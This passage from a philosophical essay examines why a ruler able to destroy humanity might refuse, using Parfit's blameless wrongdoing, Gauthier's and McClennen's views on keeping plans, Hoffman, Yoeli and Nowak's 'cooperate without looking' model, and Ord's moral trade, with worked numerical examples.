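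A person with good dispositions will sometimes do things that are wrong by the criterion. In another of Parfit's examples, Clare gives her child a small benefit when she could have given a stranger a much larger one. This is wrong by her own consequentialist standard, but she acts out of love for her child, and it would also be wrong for her to lose that love. Parfit calls this blameless wrongdoing. Similarly, if survival really is worth −10, R. N. Smart's ruler might do wrong by sparing humanity but deserve no blame.

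This defence has two weaknesses in the ruler's case. First, Parfit says the disposition not to kill should give way when an agent believes that killing would make the outcome very much better. An agent deciding about the whole future will nearly always believe that a great deal is at stake, so the exception applies just when the ruler needs the rule. Second, Parfit imagines Clare saving her child instead of several strangers. Her love may then have done more harm than good, but she is blameless because she had no reason to expect this. A ruler who knows what the weapon can do cannot use that excuse.

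### The robber and the drug

It can even be rational to make oneself irrational. Parfit adapts a case from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over his gold, the robber may kill the whole family to stop them identifying his car. If the man refuses, the robber will probably kill a child to show he is serious. The man therefore takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. When the robber tortures him, he says it is agony and asks for more. Threats no longer work on the man, so the robber has little to gain by staying.

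Taking the drug was clearly rational, but it is disputed whether the man's acts under its influence are rational too. Parfit's main opponent in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) is David Gauthier, who held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is good for the agent to have. Gauthier argued that the man's crazy acts are rational because they convince the robber. Parfit then changes the case so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows its effects. The man now achieves nothing when he burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, yet Gauthier's view still implies that this act is rational, which is very hard to believe.

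Parfit makes the same point with a second case, in which two people are stranded on a desert island and one keeps threatening to set off a bomb to enslave the other. To stay free, the second person becomes someone who ignores all threats, and makes this obvious. In a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die, but later revised his view. The table shows how his original view and two possible revisions apply to this case and to a promise that an agent could secretly break.

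| When it is rational to act on a disposition | Coconut threat | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had good reason to expect a benefit from acquiring it | Refuse and die | Keep |
| The agent has reason to think that acquiring it was beneficial overall | Refuse and die, if it once saved the agent's life | Keep |
| The agent has reason to think that having it now is beneficial | Hand over the coconut | Break |

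Gauthier wanted to show that keeping promises is rational even when it leaves a person worse off. None of these versions achieves this without also requiring a pointless death in some cases.

Gauthier also argued that nobody can consistently accept a policy while rejecting the actions it requires. If it is rational to deter an attack by intending to retaliate, he thought, it must be rational to retaliate when deterrence fails. The philosopher David Lewis accepted that the intention could be rational but denied that retaliating would be. Parfit sides with Lewis. The policy works because the agent has the intention, and the later act is only an unwelcome side effect. This seems right in the robber and bomb cases, where the later act benefits nobody.

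### Keeping to a plan

Gauthier has a better case with promises. Parfit imagines a driver whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The driver offers a stranger a large reward for taking him home, payable on arrival. But the driver cannot lie convincingly, and he always does what is best for himself at the time. Once he is home, paying will only make him worse off. The stranger can see that he will not pay, and leaves him there.

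*Rationality and Success* (Greene, 2013) discusses two ways to avoid this result. Gauthier's earlier proposal was that an agent should carry out a plan if following it maximised expected utility at some earlier time. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, which Zhao also relied on, for agents that have actually resolved to follow a plan. Under either proposal the driver pays, and he gets home because the stranger can see that he will pay.

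Lewis and others reply that such cases just reward irrationality. Greene answers that the stranger cares only whether the driver will pay, not why. A driver who would pay just to avoid guilt would also get the lift, even if that was a rational reason to pay. Greene concludes that a theory of rationality should recommend whatever choices reliably bring success, given the agent's beliefs. His own rule judges plans from the beginning, so even an agent who had no chance to make a resolution beforehand can follow the best plan.

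The main objection is that this is what J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship. If an agent adopts a rule only because of its good results, following the rule when breaking it would be better seems superstitious. Parfit asks of someone who carries out a threat after deterrence has failed, "why should she remain faithful now?" The driver can answer that paying is part of the only plan that would have got him home, but a person who retaliates pointlessly has no equally good answer.

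Gauthier eventually made a similar distinction. According to Greene, he came to think that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never made the plan. A farmer whose neighbour has helped with his harvest should therefore help in return, since both still gain. But a person whose threat has failed should not retaliate if doing so would leave them worse off than if they had never made the threat.

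Suppose other governments can tell whether the ruler would ever use the weapon, and will cooperate only if the ruler would not. Their cooperation is worth 12 units, all received before the ruler could use the weapon. If survival is otherwise worth −10, making and keeping a resolution never to use the weapon is worth 12 − 10 = +2. Using the weapon without having made the resolution is worth 0. Using it after receiving the 12 units would preserve all of them, so a ruler who decides moment by moment would do so. But other governments would have foreseen this and refused to cooperate. McClennen's view and Gauthier's later test both support keeping the resolution.

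But if cooperation is worth only 8 units, the plan is worth −2, and the ruler has no reason to adopt it. Commitment to a plan can therefore justify sparing humanity only if survival under that plan, including all its benefits, is better than extinction. Commitment is also of limited use to a ruler who makes the resolution while optimistic and later becomes a pessimist. Gauthier's original view would still support keeping the resolution, but his later test would not if keeping it made the world worse than if the ruler had never made it.

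### Different grounds for refusing to kill

A ruler might follow the rule "never use the weapon" because killing everyone is wrong whatever the consequences, because calculations that favour using it are often mistaken, or because other people need to be able to trust the ruler. These reasons support the same rule in ordinary circumstances, but not in all circumstances.

A moral constraint against causing grave harm applies even if the calculation is correct. Parfit would call it agent-relative, because it gives each person the aim of not killing rather than the shared aim of reducing the number of killings. So it forbids the ruler from using the weapon even if an empty world would be better.

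An absolute constraint against killing forbids killing one person to save a million, which many people find hard to accept. A constraint that gives way when the stakes are high enough needs a threshold, and the astronomical numbers in longtermist arguments could exceed almost any threshold. The constraint must also specify how much risk of killing someone is acceptable, or it would forbid driving to work. The acceptable level of risk matters for someone whose well-meant project might backfire, though not for the ruler, whose weapon is certain to kill everyone.

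A maximiser also cannot derive the constraint from the good effects of believing in it. Parfit makes this point about self-interest, and it applies equally here. If maximisation is the true theory, a belief that contradicts it is false, however useful. If maximisation is false, its recommending the belief is no reason to think the belief true. The ruler therefore needs independent grounds for the constraint, such as the judgement that the people alive now have a claim not to be killed, which seems at least as secure as any estimate of the future's value.

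A rule based on the chance of error is easier for a maximiser to accept. Suppose a calculation that favours destruction has a probability *r* of being mistaken. Acting on a mistaken calculation loses 100 units, and acting on a correct one gains 10. Refusing is then better if 100*r* > 10(1 − *r*), which means *r* is above about 9%. If the loss and gain are equal, *r* must be above 50%.

If the ruler's estimate of −10 already allows for error, the rule helps only if that allowance is unreliable. It may well be, because someone who already wants to use the weapon can argue away every reason for doubt. A rule adopted in advance helps only if the ruler does not reopen the question when the calculation seems convincing. It also needs to apply however high the stakes seem, since a mistake about the far future can easily make them look enormous. But the rule gives a reason to refuse only because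 the estimate might be wrong, so it would give none to a ruler who knew the estimate was right.

### Cooperating without looking

The argument from trust holds even if the calculation is correct. In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) ask why we trust people more when they help without first working out what they would have to give up. For example, a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how long it is.

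The model is a repeated game for two players. In each round, the first player receives an envelope showing how much they would gain by betraying the second. This temptation is usually low but sometimes high. The first player decides whether to open the envelope, then whether to cooperate. The second player sees both decisions and either continues or ends the relationship. If they continue, there is another round with probability *w*.

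Cooperation gives the first player *a* per round, so a lasting relationship is worth *a* ÷ (1 − *w*) in total. Betrayal gives them *L* when the temptation is low and *H* when it is high. If *p* is the probability of a low temptation, cooperating without looking is stable when

*a* ÷ (1 − *w*) ≥ *pL* + (1 − *p*)*H*

Neither player can then gain by changing only their own strategy, as long as the second player leaves if the first one looks. If the first player may look, cooperation is stable only when the relationship is worth at least *H*, because a player who sees a high temptation can act on it.

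For example, let *a* be 1 and *w* be 0.8, so that the relationship is worth 5. If *L* is 2, *H* is 20 and *p* is 90%, the average temptation is 1.8 + 2 = 3.8, so a player who never looks does better by cooperating. A player who looks will eventually find a temptation of 20 and betray their partner. If betrayal does enough harm, the partner is right to avoid anyone who looks. In simulations of populations that learn or evolve, Hoffman and colleagues found that cooperation without looking could emerge and persist. They also cite an experiment in which people thought better of someone who immediately returned a lost wallet than of someone who hesitated.

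Looking at the size of a temptation does no harm if even the largest one is worth less than the relationship, or if betrayal would barely hurt the partner. Neither condition holds for the ruler's weapon. A ruler who works out every morning whether humanity should continue is dangerous even if the answer has always been yes, and everyone else has good reason to take the weapon away. They would be much safer living with a ruler who never considers using it.

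This is a good reason for other people to want such a ruler, but a weaker reason for the ruler to refuse. Hoffman and colleagues assume that a player cannot look secretly, but a ruler could calculate in secret. The rule also fails if the highest temptation is large enough. If *H* rises from 20 to 40, the average temptation becomes 5.8, which is more than the relationship is worth. An agent that believes astronomical value depends on its choice may be in this position.

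Ignoring temptation is also different from ignoring suffering. Hoffman and colleagues say we want politicians to disregard how a decision affects their own careers, but to consider how many people a war will kill before they start it. The ruler's calculation concerns everyone's welfare, so a ban on thinking about it could do serious harm. Hoffman and colleagues think taboos often benefit the people who advocate them while harming society, and give the ban on euthanasia as an example. A ruler can avoid most of this harm by never treating mass killing as an option while still estimating how much suffering the future may contain and how to reduce it.

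### Trading with people who disagree

Agents who keep their promises can also make agreements with people who have opposite views about the future. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) uses "moral trade" to mean trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In one example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that opposes gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that supports it. Their gifts would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the combined $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both think well of.

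The trade can work even if each donor thinks their own side would spend the money better. Suppose each believes their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then values the two opposing gifts together as much as $500 for their own side. Giving $2,000 to Oxfam is better if a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

Something similar can happen between an optimist who values humanity's survival at +10 and a pessimist who values it at −10. Suppose the optimist can campaign for public spending to prevent extinction, which would raise the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and the pessimist can campaign against it, which would lower the chance by the same amount. Either can instead fund work that reduces suffering if humanity survives, and both value that work at 0.6 units. These effects are far larger than any real donor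 could expect. The table gives the optimist's estimate of the result first and the pessimist's second.

| | Pessimist campaigns | Pessimist reduces suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist campaigns | 0, 0 | +1.6, −0.4 |
| Optimist reduces suffering | −0.4, +1.6 | +1.2, +1.2 |

If both campaign, they achieve nothing, whereas if both reduce suffering, each thinks the world is 1.2 units better. They only have to agree that less suffering would improve the future, even if they disagree about whether its value is positive or negative. If their disagreement is partly about facts, they should also compare their evidence, since at least one of them must be mistaken.

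However, each does better by campaigning, whatever the other does. If the pessimist keeps the agreement, the optimist gets 1.6 by campaigning and 1.2 by keeping it. If the pessimist breaks it, the optimist gets 0 by campaigning and −0.4 by keeping it. The agreement therefore depends on trust or some way of checking. In another of Ord's examples, a vegetarian gives 1% of her income to fight poverty in return for her friend giving up meat, and they ask each other once a year how it is going. Strangers would need more assurance than this, and might also pretend to be pessimists so that others would pay them to stop campaigning.

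Compromise also fails if the parties have no aim in common. The optimist may care mainly about creating more happy people, which the pessimist may regard as worthless or even harmful. They can still cooperate on making lives less painful without changing how many there are, but only if they think this is possible. A pessimist who believes that some torture is inevitable and that nothing can outweigh it may see little value in preventing the rest.

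An agreement that satisfies both donors may still be bad for others who had no part in it. Ord sets this problem aside while he explains the gains from trade, but it is especially serious here because future people and animals have the most at stake and cannot take part in the negotiations.

The ruler has the least reason to compromise. As Ord notes, people refuse any deal they think is worse than no deal. A pessimistic donor who cannot win may settle for a future with less suffering. But a pessimistic ruler can get 0 by using the weapon, so others would have to make the future at least 10 units better by the ruler's standards, and the ruler would then no longer think survival was bad.
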